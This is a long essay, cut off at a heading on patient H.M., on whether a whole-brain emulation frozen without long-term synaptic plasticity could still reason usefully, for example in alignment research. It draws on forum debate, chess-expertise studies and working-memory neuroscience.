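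In the discussion below the essay, Byrnes describes a woman who has never studied linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices. She has textbooks and something to take notes on. At first she can't understand the textbooks, because each sentence explains one unfamiliar idea in terms of another. After some weeks they begin to make sense, because her brain has been changing as she reads. Byrnes says her notes would be useless to her without those changes. Even if she could send her finished notes back in time to herself on the first day, they wouldn't help much, because she would have one more textbook and would still need weeks of study.

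If operators reset a frozen emulation every evening, it would always be in the position of the woman on her first day. Its notes would probably also be worse than hers, because each earlier run that wrote them was on its first day too.

One reader suggested that a system should count as learning if it could keep adding useful knowledge to a database. Byrnes replied by imagining Grog, a man from 30,000 BC who has to design a cheaper LIDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, using a database drawn from 1,000 textbooks. Grog looks up a rule about the safe energy of a laser pulse but doesn't know what a laser is. The reader answered that good textbooks explain how facts fit together. Byrnes said that a person who woke up in 2100 with that era's textbooks would be just as helpless, and might need years of study before starting work.

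These examples are extreme, since the learners in them know nothing about the subject. The emulated researcher would be an expert, and many new papers in her field would use concepts she already had. Another of Byrnes's critics argued similarly that AI researchers can still make plenty of easy progress with the field's existing concepts and very little new understanding. Alignment may be different. Benson-Tilsen expects that dealing safely with AI as capable as people will require answers to philosophical problems that nobody alive could solve in the few decades available. If he is right, neither an emulation restricted to today's concepts nor the researcher herself would help much with the central problem.

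Part of Byrnes's argument applies to language models but not to brains. A language model passes its text through a fixed number of layers to produce each word, which limits how many new ideas can build on one another in that step. A brain's neurons feed back into one another, so an emulation's activity could build on itself for as long as the emulation ran. Byrnes concedes that an artificial network with feedback and a large enough changing state could in principle imitate learning with its weights fixed, but he doubts that anyone could train one in practice or run it at a reasonable cost.

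In another example from his essay, Joe spends a month learning introductory category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. Byrnes thinks a language model can imitate Joe as he is before or after that month, but not the learning that changes him in between. Similarly, a team could scan Joe's brain before or after the month, but not both, because the scan would destroy it. Before the scan, Joe would have to learn anything the team wanted the frozen emulation to understand deeply.

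Builders could make an emulation learn by giving it a learning rule that works but that no brain uses. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns against this. It describes a model whose builders used machine learning to fill in whatever they could not discover about the brain. The model behaves like a person for 30 seconds, then slowly becomes more alien as the inhuman learning rules take effect. Its builders would have an emulation that could grow, but much less reason to trust it. The essay also allows that an emulation of the brain's electrical activity alone, with no learning, might be useful and fairly easy to make.

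### What the view predicts

Neither Benson-Tilsen nor Byrnes made forecasts for particular tasks, but their arguments imply some. The table assumes that the emulated researcher has short-term plasticity and can take notes.

| Task | If long thoughts need long-term plasticity | If only growth needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds: judge whether a step in a proof follows | As good as the original | As good as the original |
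| Five minutes: find the flaw in a short proposal | Begins to struggle unless the flaw is a familiar one | As good as the original |
| An afternoon: review a paper in her own field | Loses the thread | Nearly as good, if the paper uses ideas she knew |
| A week: learn a technique from another field and apply it | Fails | Still a beginner on Friday |
| Six months: develop a new research programme | Fails | Completes familiar pieces but can't build on its own results |

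The two claims differ most in what they imply about an afternoon's work. Operators could test them by giving the emulation two papers that would each have taken the original about four hours to review, one in her own field and one in a field she had never studied. If long thoughts need long-term plasticity, the emulation should review both papers badly. If only growth needs it, the emulation should review the first paper well and the second badly.

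The growth claim also allows some very long jobs. The emulation could review familiar kinds of papers for six months, since no review would depend on the one before. But it would still review them as she did on the day of the scan. If the field adopted a new idea in the first month, somebody would have to explain it again with every paper that used it.

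## The case that skills acquired before the scan are enough

Byrnes also thought little of frozen emulations because a language model could already do some of what they could do. In 2023 he reckoned that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable language model, could answer questions about upside-down purple trees about as well as a person can, so nobody needed to scan a brain to get that ability. In the comments on *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, another reader replied with a task that was then beyond GPT-4. In this example, a team scans a gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world championship for school students, just before the exam, then gives the paper to an emulation run without synaptic plasticity. The reader had no firm belief but guessed that the emulation would score about as well as the medallist would have.

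The comparison with GPT-4 is out of date because language models have since reached gold-medal scores, but the question about the emulation is still useful. The exam takes hours and is hard even for people who have trained for years, yet it requires only mathematics they already know. A frozen emulation should therefore fail if long thoughts need long-term plasticity, and pass if only intellectual growth needs it.

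### Nine hours of mathematics

On each of the olympiad's two days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems, with scratch paper but no books or calculators. Each problem requires a proof. That allows an average of 90 minutes per problem, 18 times the five minutes at which Benson-Tilsen began to worry.

If the emulation has short-term plasticity and a simulated desk with paper, it could read a problem and recognise its type, which takes seconds and draws on years of practice. It could also work out some small cases and write them down. None of this requires it to remember anything from an hour earlier that isn't on the page. The gap in its memory before the scan might have erased any last-minute revision, but that would be a small handicap.

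Lasting memory might first matter when an approach fails. Suppose ten approaches look plausible, only one works, and each takes 15 minutes to test. A contestant who remembers his failures and never repeats one has a 60 per cent chance of finding the right approach within 90 minutes, compared with 47 per cent for one who forgets them and picks at random each time. The emulation might do worse, since its preferences would stay the same and it could keep returning to its favourite approach. But it could avoid most of this loss by writing one line about each failure.

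After an hour of failed attempts, a contestant may sense which condition in the problem is causing the trouble but be unable to put it into words, so a list of his failures would leave it out. If that sense depends on continuing neural activity, the emulation would have it for as long as the activity lasted, but if it depends on changes in his synapses, the emulation would lack it.

A contestant who is stuck on the third problem might also spend an hour on the first and then go back. By then the third problem is no longer in his working memory, so he relies on his notes and whatever his brain has stored about it. The emulation would have only the notes. It would probably lose the most when switching problems, although it could finish with each problem before starting the next. Its operators could also break the rules and run three copies, giving each the full four and a half hours for one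 problem.

Writing up a solution should be easier, because the person writing it already has the proof in front of them. The second day of the contest has three new problems and requires nothing from the first, so the operators could restart the emulation from its saved file, in the state it was in before the first session.

The operators could also measure how much the emulation relied on memory outside its notes. They would let one copy work straight through a session and reset another every half-hour, leaving its notes in place. If the two copies scored equally well, the work did not require the emulation to remember anything for more than half an hour beyond what it had written down.

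The only evidence offered in the discussion was an anecdote. The reader who proposed the test recalled asking Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher and former gold medallist, how he solved problems. In the reader's recollection, Nanda described looking inward very hard until the answers suddenly appeared. The reader called this a "butchered impression" and hoped that Nanda would correct it. Even an accurate version would not settle much, because nobody can tell by introspection whether an answer that arrives in a second draws only on skills from years of training or also depends on changes to the synapses during the previous hour.

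Byrnes was undecided about the result but explained why the emulation could score well. He thinks much of the figuring out happens during the weeks and months the student spends getting good at olympiad problems. Some probably also happens in the exam room, but possibly so little that the emulation could get a decent score without forming new long-term memories. If he is right, winning a medal depends mostly on past learning. An emulation that won one would be strong evidence against the long-thought claim, but it would not improve from one year's exam to the next.

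### davidad's position

davidad didn't take the side of the reader with the olympiad example, though he left room for it. He expected uploads made by known methods to be unable to learn, and had no strong view on whether that would make them useless for reducing the risk from AI. But he did think that the kinds of thinking they could still do would be enough if Factored Cognition is true. This is the hypothesis that hard, long reasoning can be divided into short tasks done by workers who share only written messages. He was very uncertain whether it is true.

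He did not say that Factored Cognition must be true for the remaining thinking to be enough. If a frozen emulation could work well for a whole day, it might be useful even on problems that nobody knows how to divide into ten-minute pieces. And if people can divide long reasoning in this way, each episode would only need to be long enough for one piece, not for an olympiad session. So a supporter of frozen emulations could be wrong about long episodes and right about division, or the other way round.

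davidad was also pessimistic about uploading for reasons unrelated to memory. Even if the remaining thinking were enough, and even if researchers could simulate all the true mechanisms of plasticity, he did not think that uploading "saves the world". He gave this as part of the reason that he was no longer pursuing it.

### How much of chess skill is fast

Nobody can run the olympiad test yet, but psychologists have long studied a related question in chess: how much of a player's strength comes from recognition and how much from search. Recognition means quickly recalling what to do in a familiar kind of position, and search means the slower work of imagining moves and replies. Chess suits this question because players have numerical ratings, the same people play fast and slow games, and computers can find their mistakes.

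The case for recognition goes back to the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who reported in 1946 that world-class chess players find promising moves much earlier than weaker experts, though they don't consider many more moves. According to Gobet's *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* (2003), de Groot thought the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

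In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996), Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon looked for the same effect in matches where Garry Kasparov played a whole national team of four to eight players at once. If each opponent takes three minutes over a move, a player facing six of them has about half a minute for each reply. Kasparov still played only slightly below his usual rating, which Gobet and Simon took as evidence that recognition matters more than search. Gobet later added four more matches and found that Kasparov's median performance rating was 2682, with the middle half of his results spanning about 200 points.

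Whether the loss was slight depends on what one wants from Kasparov. Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, point out that a drop of 100 points would have moved him from first in the world to around tenth. The rating system predicts the stronger player's share of the points, E, from the gap in ratings, d:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With a rating gap of 100 points, Kasparov at full strength would score about 64 per cent of the points against a hurried Kasparov. The hurried Kasparov would still be a superb player, but anyone who scanned a great scientist in the hope of breakthroughs might care a good deal about the difference between the best in the field and the tenth best.

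Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst (2003) compared how often leading grandmasters blundered in rapid and slow games. The rapid games came from six years of a tournament in Monaco, where players had less than 30 seconds a move on average. The slow games were between the same players, at about three minutes a move. They used a computer program to find blunders, which they generally defined as moves at least 1.5 pawns worse than the program's own choice. Gobet reports that the players made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in slow games and 6.85 in rapid ones. For games of 49 moves a side, that is roughly one blunder every two slow games and two every three rapid games.

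Chabris and Hearst called this loss substantial and concluded that search matters more than Gobet and Simon had claimed. Gobet argued from the same numbers that if search were the key to chess skill, cutting the thinking time to a sixth should have raised the number of blunders by more than 36.5 per cent. He also conceded that a program of this kind finds only gross errors, while the best players lose more games through an accumulation of small ones. Hurrying may therefore harm play more than the count of blunders suggests.

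The most striking figure for recognition comes from *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (Burns, 2004), which studied three samples of blitz tournaments. Blitz chess gives each player five minutes for the whole game, or 7.5 seconds a move if the game lasts 40 moves. Performance in blitz accounted for up to 81 per cent of the variance in players' ratings (a correlation of 0.9), although the players had less than 5 per cent of the usual time.

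The 81 per cent figure describes differences between players, not how much of their skill they keep in blitz. If every player made five times as many mistakes in blitz, their order would not change and the correlation could still be almost perfect. Burns also found that blitz narrowed the gap between strong and weak players, though less so among the strongest. Van Harreveld and his co-authors found a similar narrowing in games on an internet chess server and in world championship matches. The less time players had, the less well their ratings predicted who would win. They concluded that slow processes are at least as important for strong players as for weak ones.

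These studies give a lower limit on how much chess skill a frozen emulation would keep. A blitz player has only seconds for each move, and long-term plasticity probably changes little in that time, so an emulated grandmaster should keep nearly all of his blitz ability. He might also keep his slower skill, since a three-minute search takes longer than recognising a pattern but may not need lasting changes in synapses. The studies compare fast thinking with slow thinking, so they don't show whether slow thinking needs such changes.

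### Remembering a position without seeing it

The recognition theory also treats long thought as a chain of quick steps, which davidad's reaction-time argument did not. A chess player recognises a pattern that suggests a move, imagines the position after that move, recognises a pattern there, and continues. In SEARCH, Gobet's computer model of this process, a player with 150,000 stored patterns, meant to approximate a grandmaster, draws 85 per cent of the moves he considers from those patterns and the rest from general rules of thumb. These percentages are the model's predictions, not measurements of grandmasters.

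But part of the theory may weaken its use as a defence of frozen emulations. The larger patterns, called templates, have slots that a player fills with details of the current position. In *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* (1997), Gobet argued that templates help experts by letting them store information in long-term memory rapidly. If he is right, and if this storage requires long-term plasticity, a grandmaster's synapses change while he is calculating his move. A frozen emulation would then have the templates but could not store the current position in them.

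This might make little difference while the emulation could see the board. It should matter more in blindfold chess, which was also part of the Monaco tournament. Each player saw only an empty board on a screen and typed his moves, so he had to remember where all the pieces were. Chabris and Hearst found 7.63 blunders per 1,000 moves in these games, which was not reliably different from the rate in the rapid games. *Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game* (Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic, 2010) repeated the comparison with a stronger chess program and added the tournaments from 2002 to 2007.

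| Blunders per 1,000 moves | Slow games | Rapid games | Blindfold games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–1998, Chabris and Hearst | 5.02 | 6.85 | 7.63 |
| 1993–1998, Jeremic and colleagues | Not tested | 7.21 | 9.02 |
| 2002–2007, Jeremic and colleagues | Not tested | 5.84 | 8.42 |

In the later tournaments, the players made 44 per cent more blunders when they could not see the pieces, a statistically significant difference. For the earlier tournaments, Jeremic and colleagues found a significant difference when they counted blunders per move, but not per game. Even the highest of these rates is below one blunder per 100 moves, so grandmasters can keep track of a position through a whole game without seeing it.

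How blindfold chess players' brains keep track of the position is less clear. If continuing neural activity preserves it, a frozen emulation could play blindfold as well as the original. If the brain stores it in long-term memory, the emulation might play well with the board in view but lose track of a blindfold game within minutes. The olympiad contestant's scratch paper serves the same purpose as the visible board, but it contains only what he thought to write down.

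### Why chess may flatter this view

A chess player who forgot the first hour of a game could look at the board and carry on, because the best move doesn't depend on how the game reached that position, apart from a few details such as whether the king has already moved. A researcher with the same memory loss would have only her notes, which might leave out a consideration that turns out to matter.

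Chess players also choose from a short list, since a typical position allows a few dozen legal moves and the best one is always among them. Grandmasters have seen similar positions thousands of times and quickly learned whether their choices worked. In research, the right approach may be one that nobody has thought of, and it can take years to learn whether an idea was any good. Olympiad problems fall in between, because contestants have to invent their own approach but know that a proof exists and that the organisers expect some students to find it within hours.

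The difficulty of a task may also matter more than how long someone has to do it. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) analysed several million recorded chess games, and checked some of the players' decisions using positions that computers have solved completely. Collins reports in *Why Do People Make Mistakes in Chess (or Medicine or Driving)?* that the difficulty of a position could predict errors better than either the player's skill or the time available, even when difficulty meant only the share of possible moves that were blunders. If the same is true of research, an emulation might succeed at an easy task that takes all day and fail at a hard one that takes ten minutes. Good results in chess would then be a poor guide to how it would do on problems with far more ways to go wrong.

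These chess studies also miss some of the harm of not learning because they measure play within single games. Between games, grandmasters study their losses and prepare new openings. An opponent who found a way to beat the frozen emulation could try the same moves the next day, and the emulation would not remember losing to them. Its operators could put a warning in its notes, but if the winning method depended on an unfamiliar kind of position, the emulation would have to work out the ideas again during the game.

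### What the view predicts

Nobody on this side made detailed forecasts either. The table uses the same tasks as before, again for emulations that have short-term plasticity and notes. It separates one emulation working alone from a group that divides the work into short episodes.

| Task | One emulation with notes | Many short episodes, if Factored Cognition is true |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds: judge whether a step in a proof follows | As good as the original | No need to divide the task |
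| Five minutes: find the flaw in a short proposal | As good as the original | No need to divide the task |
| An afternoon: review a paper in her own field | Nearly as good, but slower because it rereads its notes | As good, though it takes more total work |
| A week: learn a technique from another field and apply it | Poor, unless the technique resembles one she knew | Succeeds by dividing the technique into steps she can already follow |
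| Six months: develop a new research programme | Solves separate problems but builds little on its own results | Makes real progress, because written messages carry the results forward |

For an emulation working alone, these predictions are almost the same as those of someone who thinks only growth needs long-term plasticity. Both expect the emulation to be useful for an afternoon but disappointing over six months, so the disagreement with Byrnes is mostly about the last column. He thinks that notes cannot replace the understanding a person gains by learning, while Factored Cognition implies that enough short tasks and written messages can. A good olympiad score would not settle this, because the exam never requires a contestant to build on an idea that was new to him last month.

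For the week-long task, supporters also suggest choosing more carefully whom to scan. If an emulation needs a technique from another field, its operators could run a second emulation, of someone who had mastered that technique, and let the two exchange messages. This would work less well for the six-month programme, since no specialist could have mastered an idea that the emulations had only just produced. A living researcher could spend several months learning the idea and then be scanned, but each update would need another volunteer.

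## How long thought can continue on neural activity alone

A frozen emulation working through a proof has to remember the last step while it looks for the next one, but it can't store that step by changing its long-term synaptic strengths. Neuroscientists have two main accounts of how a living brain holds information for a few seconds. In one, the neurons that represent the information keep firing. In the other, their synapses become temporarily stronger, so the neurons can fall silent without losing the information. An emulation with short-term plasticity could use both methods, but one without it would have to rely on continued firing.

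### Continued firing

The evidence for continued firing goes back to the 1970s. In the experiments, a monkey sees a brief cue, waits, and then earns a reward by responding to what it saw. During the wait, some neurons in the prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain behind the forehead, fire faster than usual, many only after one particular cue. If something interrupts this firing, the monkey tends to respond wrongly. The activity of such neurons in both the prefrontal and parietal cortex predicts how the animal will behave, according to *Contributions of narrow- and broad-spiking prefrontal and parietal neurons on working memory* (Mozumder, Chung and colleagues, 2024).

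The usual explanation for this persistent activity is that the neurons representing a familiar item excite one another strongly enough to keep firing after the cue disappears, while inhibitory neurons stop the activity from spreading. This works only if earlier learning has strengthened the connections within the group. A frozen emulation would keep those connections, so it could hold in mind anything for which the original brain had such a group.

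But the firing is less steady than it first appeared. Researchers used to average recordings over many trials. If neurons fire in short bursts at different moments on each trial, the average looks continuous even though every trial has gaps. Something has to maintain the memory during those gaps.

### Temporary synaptic change

Mongillo, Barak and Tsodyks (2008), in *Synaptic theory of working memory*, proposed that short-term plasticity holds items in working memory. At each synapse, their model tracks the stock of neurotransmitter ready for release (x, where 1 is a full stock) and the share of that stock that a pulse releases (u).

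du/dt = (U − u) / τ_f, and each pulse first raises u by U(1 − u)

dx/dt = (1 − x) / τ_d, and each pulse then lowers x by ux

Strength of the synapse for that pulse = J u x

Each pulse leaves extra calcium in the ending of the sending cell, which raises u. Between pulses in the model, u drifts back to its resting value U with a time constant τ_f of 1.5 seconds, and the stock refills with a time constant τ_d of 0.2 seconds. So for about a second after a burst, the synapse has a nearly full stock and still releases an unusually large share of it. J is the synapse's long-term strength, which a frozen emulation would copy from the scan and never change.

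Suppose U is 0.2, which is about right for prefrontal synapses of this kind, and a burst of firing leaves u at 0.7 and x at 0.1.

| Time after the burst | u | x | Extra facilitation left | Effect of the next pulse, compared with rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 0.70 | 0.10 | 100% | 21% |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.56 | 0.93 | 72% | 166% |
| 1.5 seconds | 0.38 | 1.00 | 37% | 141% |
| 5 seconds | 0.22 | 1.00 | 4% | 104% |

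At first the synapse is weaker than usual because it has almost run out of neurotransmitter. Half a second later it is two-thirds stronger than at rest. After five seconds hardly any of that extra strength is left, so the brain has to refresh the memory before then.

*Simulations of working memory spiking networks driven by short-term plasticity* (Tiddia, Golosio and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt the model and showed how the refreshing works. The network has 8,000 excitatory neurons and 2,000 inhibitory ones. Each of five groups of 800 excitatory neurons represents one item, and the connections within each group are already strong, as if from past learning. Extra input to one group for 350 milliseconds loads its item. When the input stops, the group falls quiet and its stock of neurotransmitter refills. But u is still high, so ordinary background activity can set off another burst, which pushes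 u back up. The cycle can repeat for as long as the background activity is strong enough, and several groups can take turns, so the network can hold several items at once.

The figure of 1.5 seconds may be too long. A reviewer of *Synaptic Encoding of Time in Working Memory*, a 2025 paper by Mongillo and Tsodyks, put the timescale of facilitation at hundreds of milliseconds. If the time constant were half a second, only 5 per cent of the extra facilitation would remain after 1.5 seconds, and the brain would have to refresh its memories about three times as often.

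### Evidence for silent memories

The best recordings so far come from Panichello, Jonikaitis and colleagues (2024), in *Intermittent rate coding and cue-specific ensembles support working memory*. They trained three monkeys to remember which of eight positions a cue had flashed in, and recorded hundreds of prefrontal neurons at once while the monkeys waited about 1.5 seconds to respond. They trained a classifier to predict the position from the neurons' activity at each moment of each trial.

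The neurons alternated between "On" states, when the classifier could read the position, and "Off" states, when it could not. On states lasted 192 milliseconds on average, and Off states lasted 146 milliseconds. During Off states, the neurons' firing fell to its ordinary background rate. The position explained 8.2 per cent of the variation in firing during On states and 0.7 per cent during Off states.

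Panichello and colleagues also looked for pairs of neurons in which one tended to fire a few milliseconds after the other, which suggests a working connection between them. The pattern of these pairs depended on the remembered position even in the Off states, as one would expect if temporarily strengthened synapses were holding the memory. Facilitation with a time constant of 1.5 seconds would decay by only about 9 per cent during an average Off state.

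This is good evidence against uninterrupted firing in that patch of cortex, but weaker evidence that synapses hold the information during gaps in firing. The researchers inferred the connections from the timing of pulses, without measuring any synapses. Neurons in another part of the brain might also have kept firing throughout.

Experiments on people suggest the same over longer gaps. Rose and colleagues (2016) asked people to remember two items, then told them which one they would need first. During the wait, the researchers could detect only that item in brain scans. A magnetic pulse to the brain made the other item detectable again, and people could still recall it when asked. Schneegans and Bays (2017) objected that an item's reappearance in a scan doesn't prove it had been stored without ongoing neural activity. *A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity*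 reports other experiments in which people could recall a target's position better than chance with no continuously sustained brain activity. The researchers reproduced this result in a simulation with short-term plasticity.

Silent storage seems much better suited to keeping information than to working on it. Masse (2019), in *Circuit mechanisms for the maintenance and manipulation of information in working memory*, trained artificial networks of 100 neurons with short-term plasticity and penalised them for high activity. In one task, a network was shown dots moving in some direction and, after a one-second wait, had to report whether a second set of dots moved the same way. By the end of the wait, 15 of 20 networks had little or no trace of the direction in their firing, though it could be read perfectly from their synapses. Masse then swapped in firing patterns from other trials, and 14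 of these 15 networks did as well as before. When he swapped the temporary synaptic strengths instead, the accuracy of the same 14 fell to chance. Some networks could store the direction silently for two seconds, but none could for 2.5.

In a harder version, the networks had to judge whether the new direction was the old one turned by 90 degrees. All 20 networks now kept some of the information in their firing, despite the penalty. Across several tasks, the more a network had to transform what it remembered, the more it kept firing. Masse, Rosen and Freedman (2020) likewise tie the mechanism to the task's demands in *Reevaluating the Role of Persistent Neural Activity in Short-Term Memory*.

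So the researcher's emulation would probably use neural activity for most of its reasoning and temporary synaptic changes to hold what it had briefly set aside, neither of which requires long-term plasticity.

### Memories of order and new combinations

Facilitation fades too quickly to explain Rose's result, in which people set an item aside for several seconds. In their 2025 paper, Mongillo and Tsodyks added augmentation, another form of short-term plasticity, which builds up slowly and fades with a time constant of roughly ten seconds. In one simulation, they set the time constant to 20 seconds and withdrew support from one item for eight seconds. After that gap, 67 per cent of the augmentation remains, compared with less than 1 per cent of the facilitation. When they restored the support, the item became active again.

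Augmentation might also record order. Each burst that refreshes an item strengthens its synapses a little more, so the item held in memory longest has the strongest synapses. These differences let the model replay a new sequence after a single presentation. *Synaptic footprints of time in working memory*, a commentary on the work, notes that the model is conceptual and isn't based on particular recordings. But the model makes the testable prediction that blocking augmentation should harm people's memory for the order and timing of items but not for the items themselves. An emulation with facilitation but not augmentation might then remember three steps of an argument but forget their order.

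Thinking also requires linking familiar ideas in new combinations. A mathematician who reads "let k be the number of edges" already knows the letter and the concept but has to link them for the next few minutes. Facilitation cannot easily form this link because it depends only on the sending neuron, not on which cells receive the signal. *A Spiking Working Memory Model Based on Hebbian Short-Term Potentiation* (Fiebig and Lansner, 2017) concludes that facilitation cannot account for how people encode new associations. The paper instead tests a fast potentiation that strengthens a synapse when the neurons on both sides are active together and fades afterwards.

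Builders could easily leave this mechanism out by mistake, since it strengthens synapses in much the same way as long-term potentiation. Without it, the emulation might struggle even with Byrnes's upside-down purple tree, a new combination of familiar things, unless continued firing can link them in some other way. The phrase "with short-term plasticity" could therefore describe quite different emulations, depending on which kinds of plasticity their builders included.

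### Leaving out short-term plasticity altogether

An emulation with no short-term plasticity could still hold an item in memory by continued firing. *Robust and brain-like working memory through short-term synaptic plasticity* (2022) compared artificial neural networks trained with and without short-term plasticity. Both kinds held an item through a distraction. The networks with it behaved more like a monkey's prefrontal cortex and tolerated damage better.

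This comparison favors the emulation more than it seems to, because training had found connection strengths for the second kind of network that worked without short-term plasticity, while the emulation's would come from a brain that had always had it. Masse's swapping test is closer to the emulation's situation, since most of his networks had come to depend on temporary synaptic changes and failed when he replaced them.

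The builders would also have to choose a single fixed value of ux for every synapse. If they chose the resting value, busy synapses would be too strong. The example synapse from Hennig's simplest model would be about six times too strong throughout a burst of ten pulses a second. If they chose a value typical of busy periods, quiet synapses would be too weak. Circuits would then probably fire out of control or fail to respond, and either would disrupt a thought within a second.

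Even if the builders found values that avoided this, the emulation would probably hold fewer things in mind. Tiddia and colleagues cite a simulation in which a network kept many memories active at once with facilitation and far fewer without it. *The neurodynamical basis of multi-item working memory capacity* found that longer-lasting facilitation raised the limit further, but when it lasted too long, the network no longer favoured the most recent items the way people do. Someone who normally holds four items in mind might manage a conversation with only two, but would have trouble comparing two cases of a proof while remembering what she was trying to prove.

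There seems to be little reason to accept these losses. Short-term plasticity takes little computation to include, and researchers have measured it far better than long-term plasticity. An approximate version is also less dangerous than an approximate learning rule. If u is wrong, it drifts back to U within seconds, so the error fades instead of growing.

### From seconds to an afternoon

Neither continued firing nor refreshed synapses has a built-in time limit, so an emulation could in principle keep one idea in mind all afternoon by refreshing it every second or two. The limit is on how many ideas it can hold at once. People can typically repeat back a list of about four unrelated items, and a new item tends to displace an old one.

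Suppose the researcher reviews a paper for four hours and reaches one intermediate conclusion every five minutes. By the end she has 48 of them, but she can keep only four active at once. She might have written some down, and others will no longer matter. But if she can still use the rest, her brain must have stored them outside her working memory.

Ericsson and Kintsch (1995), in *Long-Term Working Memory*, proposed that experts store such results in long-term memory within seconds and keep in mind only a few cues for retrieving them. On their account, this skill works only within the expert's own field. It requires a large body of relevant knowledge to attach new information to, and enough experience of the task to foresee what will be needed later.

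Their main evidence comes from studies that interrupt people while they are remembering something. In ordinary short-term memory, people who see three consonants and then count backwards remember only about one set in ten after 18 seconds. Experts' memory for material in their own field survives interruption much better. Charness (1976) showed chess players a position for a few seconds and then gave them another task for half a minute, and their recall fell only slightly.

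Reading gives a similar result. In the 1980s, Glanzer and his colleagues showed people a text one sentence at a time and interrupted them between sentences with an unrelated task such as arithmetic. These readers understood the text as well as people who had not been interrupted, and took only a fraction of a second longer to read the next sentence, as though they needed a moment to find their place.

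Ericsson and Kintsch also drew on a student known as S.F., who practised memorising random digits for more than 230 hours. The number he could recall rose from seven to 79. He was a runner and coded groups of digits as running times, so that 3492 became a near-record time for the mile. When he switched to letters, his limit fell back to about six, which suggests that he had learned to store digits in long-term memory rather than enlarged his working memory. At the end of a session he could recall most of its digit groups.

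If Ericsson and Kintsch are right, and the storage they describe needs long-term plasticity, a frozen emulation would lose one of the main things that made its original an expert. It would keep the knowledge she attached new results to, but it could not attach any more. Her skill at storing results would not be a compiled skill, because each use of it changes the brain. Gobet's theory of chess templates implies the same about a grandmaster who calculates without seeing the board.

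But psychologists and neuroscientists mean different things by "long-term". For Ericsson and Kintsch, long-term memory is whatever survives after attention moves elsewhere, even if that is only for half a minute. Some temporary synaptic changes last that long. With a time constant of 20 seconds, 22 per cent of a synapse's augmentation remains after 30 seconds. Another form of short-term enhancement, called potentiation like the long-term kind, lasts for minutes. The chess and reading experiments are therefore compatible with a frozen emulation that includes these slower kinds of short-term plasticity.

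S.F.'s recall at the end of a session is harder to explain this way, because it outlasted them. It shows that his brain had stored the digits, but not that he needed durable storage to repeat each list a minute or two after hearing it. A person may also store many things during an afternoon's thinking that the thinking doesn't require. Longer interruptions would be more informative. If a researcher can put down a review for an hour, talk about something else, and pick up the argument without her notes, short-term plasticity probably didn't preserve it. Most researchers would say they do this every day, though the papers on their desks also help remind them. People whose amnesia prevents them from storing new facts provide a more direct test.

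### Lasting change within seconds

Long-term plasticity may be too slow to take part in a thought at all. The standard laboratory procedures for inducing it repeat a stimulus many times, and spike-timing-dependent plasticity requires two connected neurons to fire within tens of milliseconds of each other. If so, an idea that occurs to someone once would cause little lasting change in the brain.

Work on the hippocampus has weakened this argument. The hippocampus is essential for forming new memories of events, and it contains place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. Bittner and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioral time scale synaptic plasticity underlies CA1 place fields*, recorded from such cells while mice ran on a treadmill. Occasionally a silent cell produced a plateau potential, a large and unusually long electrical event in its dendrites, the branches that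 receive signals. On later laps, the cell fired around the place where this had happened. The researchers could also turn a silent cell into a place cell by injecting current to cause a plateau potential, sometimes just once.

The plateau strengthened synapses that had been active up to several seconds before or after it, even though they had not helped to cause it. On the next lap, the cell began to fire before the mouse reached the spot. A single plateau was enough to link events seconds apart, and a person needs to do roughly the same to connect the beginning of an argument with its end.

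Milstein and colleagues (2021) found that a plateau can also weaken synapses that are already strong, so a second plateau in a new place can move a cell's preferred location there. Jain and colleagues (2024) found that an enzyme involved in this kind of plasticity did not become active in the dendrites until tens of seconds after the stimulation. Some of the chemistry therefore continues after the event that triggers it, but the change can still affect the animal's next lap.

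This means we can't assume that the learning rule changes nothing important in the first minute of thought. In that minute, a living hippocampus might already have stored something that the researcher will use in the next. But the experiments don't show that reasoning depends on such storage. They tested mice learning their position on a belt, and a mouse can run a lap well while its place cells are changing. A frozen emulation would keep the place cells it had at the scan, and might find its simulated office permanently unfamiliar but still do algebra just as well.

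### Processes that last for hours

Some changes inside neurons are much slower than augmentation but still fade by themselves, like the chemical changes in the insular cortex that seem to underlie taste aversion. Byrnes argues that if researchers building an emulation assumed that only the last few seconds matter, their measurements of these neurons would make no sense. Two neurons that looked the same and received the same input could respond differently depending on what the animal had eaten that morning.

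Byrnes suspects that taste aversions, which an emulated scientist could do without, are one case of a more general effect. He thinks people can more easily recall and use a concept they were thinking about three hours ago than one they last thought about the day before, and that an emulation might need this effect to do good science. He recalled reading a paper that proposed a molecular mechanism for something like it but could not find the paper again.

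The effect is familiar from ordinary work, but it has at least two possible explanations. The neurons that represent the concept might stay slightly more excitable for a few hours after use, as neurons in the insular cortex seem to do, or the morning's thinking might have left an ordinary lasting memory, which is easier to recall while it is fresh. A frozen emulation could not form the lasting memory, but its builders could add the extra excitability without solving long-term plasticity, by giving each neuron a variable that rises with use and decays over hours.

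Such a variable would take little computation to simulate, since the brain has thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses. Errors in it would fade instead of accumulating. It could make concepts the emulation had used in the morning easier to reach that afternoon, if the person who was scanned already had those concepts, but it could not bring back the conclusion the emulation had drawn from them.

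## What people and animals can do when plasticity is impaired

Researchers cannot temporarily switch off long-term plasticity throughout a person's brain to test how well they think. The nearest evidence comes from people whose brain damage stops them from storing new facts and events, and from animals in which researchers have blocked some kinds of synaptic change. Neither group closely matches a frozen emulation, so what the evidence shows depends on what each group had lost and what it still had.

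### Patient H.M.

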